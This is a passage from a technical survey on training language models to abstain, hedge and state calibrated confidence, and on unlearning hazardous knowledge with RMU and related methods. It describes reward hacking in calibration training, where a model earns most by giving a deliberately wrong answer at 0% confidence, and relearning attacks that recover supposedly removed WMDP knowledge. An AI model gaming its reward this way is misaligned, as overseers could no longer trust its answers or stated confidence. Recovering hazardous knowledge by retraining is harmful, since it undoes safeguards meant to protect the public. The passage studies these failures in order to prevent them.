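A simpler scheme, the ternary reward, gives $+1$ for a right answer, $-1$ for a wrong one and a fixed value $a$ for an abstention. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is $2p-1$, which exceeds $a$ when $p$ is above $(1+a)/2$. With $a = 0$ the threshold is 50%.

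These formulas describe what a model gains by abstaining at the right time. They don't ensure that it can estimate $p$.

### How the reward changes the training signal

Many studies that tried such rewards used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for all responses to that question, divided by the spread of those rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

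Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and two responses are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. Before division by the spread, the advantages are:

| Response | Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 | Rewards of 1, −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right (two) | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| Wrong (four) | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Abstention (two) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

In the middle column, training discourages an abstention exactly as much as an error. In the last column, the average reward is $-0.25$, so an abstention beats it and becomes more likely. Right answers still get the strongest push. With the threshold reward, the advantage of an abstention in this group is

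$$\tfrac{6}{8}\left(t - \tfrac{1}{3}\right),$$

because six of the eight responses were attempts and a third of those were right. Training favours abstention whenever the model's success rate is below the threshold.

This signal disappears if the responses are too alike. If all eight are attempts, changing $t$ shifts every reward by the same amount, so the advantages stay the same and a heavier penalty for errors has no direct effect. If all eight are abstentions, every advantage is zero and the reward does not encourage the model to try again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how training with penalties for errors can collapse into constant abstention, and finds that a direct penalty on changes to the weights would resist this collapse better than the usual KL penalty does.

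### What a ternary reward gains and costs

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for GRPO training. The binary reward was $+1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for anything else, and the ternary reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model got right and wrong, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The models abstained on the rest. In half of the tests, they could read retrieved documents.

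| Model | Before training: right / wrong | Binary reward: right / wrong | Ternary reward: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

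With the binary reward, abstention almost vanished. The ternary reward brought it back and removed between three and eight errors for every correct answer lost. Only the reward differed, so this is unusually clear evidence that the reward can eliminate or preserve abstention.

The ternary reward also did better than R-Tuning. Without documents, the R-Tuning version of Llama got fewer questions right (19.9%) and more wrong (33.5%). But on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, even the models trained with the ternary reward gave more wrong answers than right ones, so they would have scored higher on Wei and colleagues' measure, right answers minus wrong ones, if they had abstained every time.

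In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining as they trained two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The second column shows the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
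|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The figures are percentages from a test of about 100 questions, so small differences mean little. The results at the highest and lowest rewards make sense, however. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model never gains by abstaining when the reward for it is −0.5. When the reward is 0.3, Granite would need to be 65% sure of an answer to justify giving it, but it got only 47% right when it had to answer everything. If it had been as selective as it was with a reward of 0, it would have earned 0.32 per question, hardly more than the 0.30 it got by always abstaining. The collapse may therefore reflect how little Granite knew more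 than a failure of the training.

Open-ended mathematics caused the opposite problem, with too few abstentions to reward. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to 0.03% of the problems, even when explicitly invited to, so only about one group of eight responses in 400 would contain an abstention. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the model never abstained.

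Jha and colleagues got the model to abstain by first using SFT on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. It made 8 points fewer errors than the model trained by reinforcement learning alone but gave 31 points fewer right answers, which is a poor trade for most uses. Labels based on what the model had got wrong led to even worse results, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues think this is because "I don't know" made up about 60% of answers after SFT on these labels, compared with 30% for the random ones. If so, the result may not contradict Kang and colleagues' finding that abstentions in training should match the gaps in a model's knowledge.

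### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

If a question about a dog can't be answered without knowing the dog's weight, "I don't know" isn't much help to the owner, who needs to hear that the answer depends on the weight. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) therefore rewarded a 3B model for naming the missing information. On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model judged its explanation correct. On an answerable question, it earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lost 1 for abstaining.

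This reward serves a different purpose from the ternary one. It teaches the model to recognise defective questions, but it encourages guessing on sound questions whose answers the model doesn't know, because a wrong guess loses no points and an abstention loses one.

The model first trained on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then with GRPO on a mix of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. The table shows the percentages on the researchers' own test.

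| Training | Right answers, answerable questions | Needless abstentions | Abstentions, unanswerable questions | Abstentions with a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| None, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| SFT only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Full method | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
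| Full method, no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |

Training without unanswerable questions reproduced the hallucination tax, as the model became much more accurate but almost stopped abstaining. Including them lowered accuracy by about ten points. The second row shows that five examples in the prompt, with no training, raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%, so the original model already had much of the ability to abstain.

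The gains were smaller on tests from other sources. Abstention rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on one of them and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware. Liang and colleagues built their main test the same way as their SFT data, so some of the improvement on that test may come from familiarity with its style.

### Adjusting for difficulty

A ternary reward gives abstaining the same value on every question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the advantage of an abstention according to how hard the model finds the question. It adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts in the group that are right. In the earlier group of eight, $\hat{p}$ is a third, so the advantage of an abstention rises from about 0.30 (after division by the spread) to 0.63. If every attempt had been right, the adjustment would have been $-1$.

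They changed the advantage rather than the reward because a higher reward for abstaining also raises the group's average reward, which weakens the push towards right answers on hard questions. When they tried changing the reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

TIAR's benefit over TruthRL's reward was slight at best. TIAR did better on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets, using a score that penalizes both missed and needless abstentions. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would still do better on at least 17 subsets by chance more than a third of the time. Average accuracy was almost identical, at 72.6% and 72.7%. Each result came from a single training run, and chance seems to have had a considerable effect, since a weight of 0.3 on the adjustment made the model worse while weights of 0.5 and 1 did not.

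### Training a separate selector

All of these methods train the answering model to decide when to abstain. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with training a separate selector to judge the answers of an unchanged model. For reinforcement learning, they stated a threshold $t$ in each prompt and used the threshold reward. Their four variants, all tried on Qwen3-14B, differed in how many responses they compared at once, how many thresholds each question was paired with, and whether the penalty matched the stated threshold.

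The selector was a copy of the same model, lightly fine-tuned to predict whether an answer was correct. The system showed an answer only if the predicted probability that it was correct was above $t$. Another filter, which needed less compute, prompted the original model to say whether its answer was correct and adjusted the resulting probability using 500 other questions. The table shows results on TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning had not used.

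| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, four variants | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% | −0.027 to +0.009 |
| Original model with the cheap filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Original model with the trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made the model more cautious, but no variant scored as well on average as the low-compute filter, and no difference between variants was consistent across three repetitions. The trained selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. On Natural Questions, however, every method scored below zero, so even the selector did worse than always abstaining.

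The reinforcement learning experiment was small, with 504 questions and 252 updates per run on one machine. The selector learned from 2,000 questions, so the two methods differed in both data and amount of training. Terven and colleagues say their results don't show that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention. In an earlier experiment, they found that the threshold reward beat a reward of 1, 0 and 0 for all three models they tried, but they judged the models by the scoring rule that one of the two groups had trained on.

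The stated threshold also had little effect on coverage. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only 2.0 points in the variant trained with matching penalties and by 2.2 points in a variant trained with a fixed penalty. The small response therefore seems to come from the wording of the prompt, not from the reward.

### Training only for accuracy

If a separate selector works this well, developers may not need to teach the answering model to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a method called TAPS. The researchers trained a model with a binary reward, the kind that makes models stop abstaining, and then added a confidence estimator that withheld the model's doubtful answers.

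To compare methods fairly, they adjusted the estimator until TAPS answered the same share of questions as the competing method. A model can then have a lower error rate only if it gets more answers right or is better at choosing which answers to withhold.

TruthRL did better than adding an estimator to the untrained model to decide which answers to withhold. Of the answers withheld by a crude estimator based on token probabilities, 59.5% would have been wrong. For semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, the figure was 84.6%, about the same as TruthRL's 84.3%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving more right answers. So training with a ternary reward taught the model to abstain well, but no better than semantic entropy did without that training.

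TAPS worked best with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In that setup, across three models and three sets of factual questions, TAPS's selective risk averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. The lead over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On the other two models, TAPS's selective risk averaged 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's.

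The main advantage of TAPS is that a developer can make it more or less cautious by moving a threshold, whereas a model that has learned to abstain is hard to adjust. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, which should move the break-even confidence from 25% to 75%. In eight of nine cases, the share of questions answered varied by less than five points. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of the questions. Jha and colleagues had found that Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining over a similar range of rewards. They used smaller models and multiple-choice questions, but neither study shows which difference matters.

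The approach has limits. Training for accuracy often made the model's own signs of confidence less reliable, especially in Llama, so the probe had to be fitted again after training. All the test questions had answers, so the results don't show whether an estimator would catch a problem with a missing condition, the kind of problem where the hallucination tax appears. As with any separate filter, anyone who runs the model without the estimator still gets the model's guesses.

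## Training models to hedge and to state their confidence

TAPS shows users only the answers that its confidence estimator scores highly. A model can instead give a doubtful answer and state its confidence, leaving users to decide whether to rely on the answer.

Stating confidence helps only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and 0.20 means an average gap of 20 percentage points.

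However, a low ECE does not make hedging useful. If a model gets 60% of its answers right and attaches "60% sure" to every one, its ECE is zero, but users can't tell which answers to check. A model that attaches "90% sure" to half its answers and "30% sure" to the rest, and is right at those rates, also has an ECE of zero, but its hedges show users which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Two other measures separate these models. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.50 for the model that hedges everything and 0.81 for the other. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the model that hedges everything scores 0.24, while the other scores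 0.15.

### How preference training discourages doubt

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the probabilities that the pre-trained GPT-4 assigned to answer options in MMLU questions closely matched how often those options were right. After post-training, which included RLHF, the match was much worse.

This test used token probabilities, which RLHF can distort even if the model's knowledge is unchanged. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and option B 0.3, and these match their chances of being right. If the reward equals the chance of being right and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal RLHF solution gives A a probability above 0.99. The model now picks its best guess almost every time, which is sensible in an exam, but its probabilities no longer match its chances of being right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that the base and SFT versions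 of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than a version that had also been through DPO. It attributes this to the loss, since imitation rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data and DPO does not, though the DPO stage also used different data.

Preference training can discourage hedging in words too. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 MMLU questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt. With 48 other prompts, most of which asked for a level of certainty, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, models without RLHF expressed doubt more often than certainty, while those with RLHF expressed certainty more often.

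To look for the cause, the researchers gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, with replies worded in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. The preference data used to train this reward model had a much weaker bias against doubt, with expressions of doubt in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Some of that difference may be justified, because people could have rejected hedged texts for being wrong.

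Losing hedges matters because people take a plain answer as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants only the opening words of an AI's answers to hard questions about capitals. Participants relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they looked up the answer themselves about 90% of the time. In a separate 50-round game with feedback after each choice, one group saw five overconfident errors early on. Even after the wording became reliable, that group made the right choice only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had seen five underconfident answers instead.

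Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias towards high numbers. They made two copies of each response, one with a stated confidence between 7 and 10 and the other with one between 0 and 3. Reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the response was bad. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, models trained with PPO or DPO mostly stated high confidence, while the SFT models they came from stated a wider range of confidence levels.

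Leng and colleagues' results are more mixed than their statement that PPO made calibration worse. For Llama-3-8B, PPO lowered the ECE in nine of twelve comparisons with the SFT model. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, for example, the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. A model whose stated confidence is always near 100% becomes better calibrated just by getting more answers right.

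### Imitating measured confidence

SFT needs examples of the right confidence, which depends on what the model can do. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, based these labels on GPT-3's accuracy on different types of arithmetic problem. If GPT-3 got 30% of a type right, they labelled every answer of that type "30%", even an easy one such as 10 × 10 = 100. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 labelled answers to addition and subtraction problems. The answers stayed fixed, so the training could improve only the stated confidence.

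Comparing the fine-tuned model with a baseline that gave every answer the same confidence, chosen to fit the training problems, directly tests for uniform hedging. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the model had a Brier score of 0.220 and the baseline 0.341 (lower is better). But on multiplication and division, the model scored 0.155 and the baseline 0.153. GPT-3's token probabilities, without fine-tuning, did better there at 0.104.

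GPT-3 was also underconfident on the questions with several right answers. It typically got 65% of these right, compared with 21% of the training problems, but its stated confidence did not rise enough to match.

### Preference training that rewards suitable doubt

Leng and colleagues tried two changes to RLHF. In PPO-M, they fine-tuned the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. In PPO-C, they left the reward model alone and removed the stated confidence before scoring each response. They then adjusted the score:

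$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5).$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score without the confidence statement, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, a response that scores 2 gets 2.8 with 90% confidence and 1.6 with 30%. A response that scores 0 gets −0.8 with 90% confidence and 0.4 with 30%.

Neither method requires information about which answers are right, so both use preference as a stand-in for correctness. When Llama-3-8B answered CommonsenseQA questions directly, PPO-C reduced its ECE from 0.17 to 0.05 compared with ordinary PPO, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. The AUROC was 0.58 in both cases, so the model had evidently become less confident overall, but its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. General ability changed little, with MT-Bench scores of 8.00 after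 PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on how their answers would come across to someone who didn't know the answer. Mistral-7B wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. Another model, the listener, read each response with the answer blanked out and gave a probability of accepting it, so it had to judge mainly by the wording. The researchers then ranked the responses to make pairs for DPO:

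1. right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, ranked equally
2. right answers that it rejected
3. wrong answers that it accepted.

This ranking penalizes false confidence most. Oddly, it also places a wrong answer with a hedge above a right answer with the same hedge.

In tests with the simulated listener, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.74. A control model, trained with DPO to prefer right answers regardless of wording, reached only 0.58. Both models were trained with the same loss, so the listener's judgements account for most of the improvement. The researchers also asked five people to accept or reject answers to 100 questions, and excluded questions whose answers the participants already knew. The participants accepted 17 of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 32 of the original model's. They accepted about the same number of right answers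 from each, 30 from the trained model and 31 from the original.

After training, the LACIE model also abstained on 25% of the TriviaQA questions, up from 0.8%, although no training example showed an abstention. The original model could answer some of these questions. Asked which number one single came from a Diana Ross album, it correctly named "Upside Down", while the trained model answered that it wasn't familiar with her work. The trained model's confident answers could also be rude. It added "Duh" when giving the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor with 100% confidence.

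The caution carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The model's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

PPO-C adjusts the reward linearly with stated confidence, so the model does best by claiming either 0% or 100%. Suppose a response will score either above average or equally far below it. If the higher score is more likely, the model maximizes its expected reward by claiming 100%. A squared penalty avoids this problem.

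Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer, and then state a probability $q$ that its answer was right. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

Let $p$ be the true chance that the answer is right. The average penalty is then

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

and the expected reward is

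$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

Only the middle term depends on $q$, and it disappears when $q = p$. The model therefore earns most by stating the true probability. For $p = 0.6$:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.2375 |

Overclaiming gains a little when the answer is right but loses much more when it is wrong.

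The reward also favours accuracy. With $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which grows as $p$ does, so the model should choose the answer most likely to be right. Without the initial $c$, the expected reward would be $-p(1-p)$. The model could then get the maximum reward, zero, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would get −0.24 on average.

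Some other penalties create the same incentive even with $c$ included. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest 60% answer earns about −0.07 on average, still less than the deliberate error. Damani and colleagues prove that a correctness reward can prevent this only if it is large enough relative to the penalty. No reward is large enough for the logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that this kind of reward hacking occurs on practical datasets.

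Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
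|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training for correctness alone, the ECE equalled the share of wrong answers in both settings and the AUROC was no better than chance, as one would expect from a model that reports near-certainty every time. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The higher AUROC shows that the model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The benefit partly transferred to new tasks, but the ECE there was still high, at 0.21. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could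 give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

The model trained for correctness never practised stating its confidence, so the comparison is somewhat uneven. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first helped only slightly, lowering its ECE on HotpotQA to 0.34. The calibration-trained model reached 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis, so the training seems to have mattered much more than the prompt.

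Training on mathematics gave similar results, with an ECE of 0.10 instead of 0.26 and almost the same accuracy. A variant that began with SFT on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis was better calibrated on other subjects, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without SFT. Damani and colleagues suspect that the SFT made the model forget some of its skills.

The reward formula doesn't guarantee that training will find the best confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns only from confidence values that the model happens to produce. A model that says 95% almost every time gets little chance to learn that 60% would earn more. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) also criticizes the reward because a right answer and a wrong one both earn zero if the model states 0% confidence.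 It proposes an alternative that always scores right answers higher than wrong ones.

### Do current models hedge when they are wrong?

Some newer models state more realistic confidence levels when asked. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, Scale found that OpenAI's o1 answered 8.0% of questions correctly with an average confidence of 93%. The later o3 answered 20.3% correctly with an average confidence of 55%. o3 was still far too confident, and the comparison doesn't show which part of its training helped.

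Most users don't ask for a confidence number, so they depend on hedges the model offers unprompted. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested these hedges in five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and in one that didn't name its subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

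The models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong somewhat more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but hedging was a weak predictor of errors overall, with an AUROC of 0.56. When a question left out its subject, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and they hedged their wrong guesses slightly more often than their wrong answers to clear questions (27.3% compared with 22.3%), a difference that could be due to chance.

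The system prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Gemma 4 hedged 39% of its wrong answers, about twice the 19% for the older Gemma 3 27B. That alone doesn't show that Gemma 4 was better at judging when it might be wrong, because a model that hedged more often on right and wrong answers alike would also hedge more of its errors.

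## Removing hazardous knowledge instead of refusing to share it

Training a model to refuse or hedge leaves its knowledge in place, so anyone who can download the weights can retrain it to share that knowledge. Some researchers have therefore tried to remove hazardous knowledge from the model, which they call unlearning. If this works, the model no longer has that knowledge to withhold.

### Scrambling activations with RMU

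In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), the test has about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They cover facts close to dangerous ones, such as background that someone would have to learn first. Li and colleagues kept another 122 biology questions private because they were too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the more sensitive ones.

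Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the model's activations. The unlearning loss that Jain and colleagues tested lowers the probability of an unwanted response, but RMU's loss doesn't mention responses at all. It has one term for hazardous text $x_f$ and another for ordinary text $x_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \|M_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \|M_\theta(t) - M_0(t)\|^2\right].$$

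Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer for token $t$, $M_0(t)$ is its value in the original model, and $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the lengths of the texts. The unit vector $u$ has a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets how far to push the activations. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$. Training then pulls the activation for every token of hazardous text towards (6, 8), whatever the token means. If a token starts at (1, 2), its forget loss is $25 + 36 = 61$. On ordinary text, moving an activation from (2, 1) to (2, 2) adds a penalty of $\alpha$. Later layers receive large, meaningless activations for hazardous text and nearly normal ones for ordinary text.

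Li and colleagues used biology papers and cybersecurity documents as the hazardous text and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability. The table shows each score before and after RMU. Random guessing would score 25% on WMDP and MMLU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
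|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2% | 44.0 → 28.2% | 58.1 → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7% | 49.7 → 29.0% | 72.6 → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0% | 52.0 → 30.8% | 68.2 → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Three older unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. The one that removed the most biology still left the model at 43.8% on the biology questions and cut its MT-Bench score to 1.43. RMU lowered the model's average MMLU score only slightly, but the model also lost introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous material. This is over-generalization again, but here it affects what the model can answer rather than what it is willing to answer.

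A score near 25% is also a little suspicious. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model that knew no virology but was good at taking tests could therefore beat 31%. RMU may be disrupting how the model handles such questions as well as what it knows about them.

Li and colleagues tested the unlearned models for leftover knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations picked the right answer only slightly more often than chance, and an automated jailbreak that worked quickly on the original Yi-34B got only gibberish from the unlearned version. But the jailbreak test used just two prompts, and neither test shows what the weights still contain. They intended unlearning mainly for companies that serve their own models and can apply it after any fine-tuning a customer requests.

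### Hidden or removed?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if the final weights would have been no different, apart from chance, had the answer been 1949. In symbols,

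$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning, $U(\theta)$ the weights afterwards, and $I$ the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the weights still depend on the answer but the model no longer gives it, the fact is hidden.

Nobody can calculate whether a large model still contains the facts it was trained to unlearn, so researchers often retrain it on those facts and see how quickly they return. But retraining would also teach the facts to a model that had never known them, so a quick return doesn't show whether they were still there.

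To avoid this, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of different historical events. If the model can answer questions about the held-out facts again, the retraining can't have taught it the answers, so they must have been in the weights all along. The retraining instead undoes a general tendency not to answer questions of that kind.

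A control experiment supports this reasoning. When a model that had never seen a set of made-up birthdays received the same training, it got at most 31.2% of the held-out birthdays right.

They measured the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

In Llama 3 8B, this was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested: RMU, training that raises the loss on the facts, and training on wrong answers. The result held for the dates of twentieth-century events, for MMLU subjects and for a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. In each case, the strength of unlearning was set so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

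The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would put the unlearned model at 61.6%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model would have 81% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, the model still recovered many of the dates.

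The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning. When the researchers first taught the model the made-up birthdays and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the model had originally known nearly all the birthdays, 35% is about what the untaught control would get, so those two methods may have removed the facts. Tests that teach a model new facts and then unlearn them could make a method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

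A high recovery rate on the test shows that knowledge was hidden, but a low one doesn't prove that it is gone, since a method might hide each fact in a separate way that retraining on other facts doesn't undo. The test also doesn't suit skills such as coding, where practice on one problem helps with the next. Newer methods do better on the test, at least in part. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a term to RMU that lowers accuracy after relearning, both on the historical dates and on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

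### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

RMU and similar methods may fail because the models they produce are poor imitations of models that never learned the hazardous knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested a nearly perfect imitation in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models behaved almost identically.

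When the researchers trained both models on Korean again, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same oracle, learned about as slowly as the oracle itself. The two imitators differed only in their starting weights, so the lingering ability must have come from the old weights. The same thing happened with models that had learned multiplication and division in addition to simpler arithmetic.

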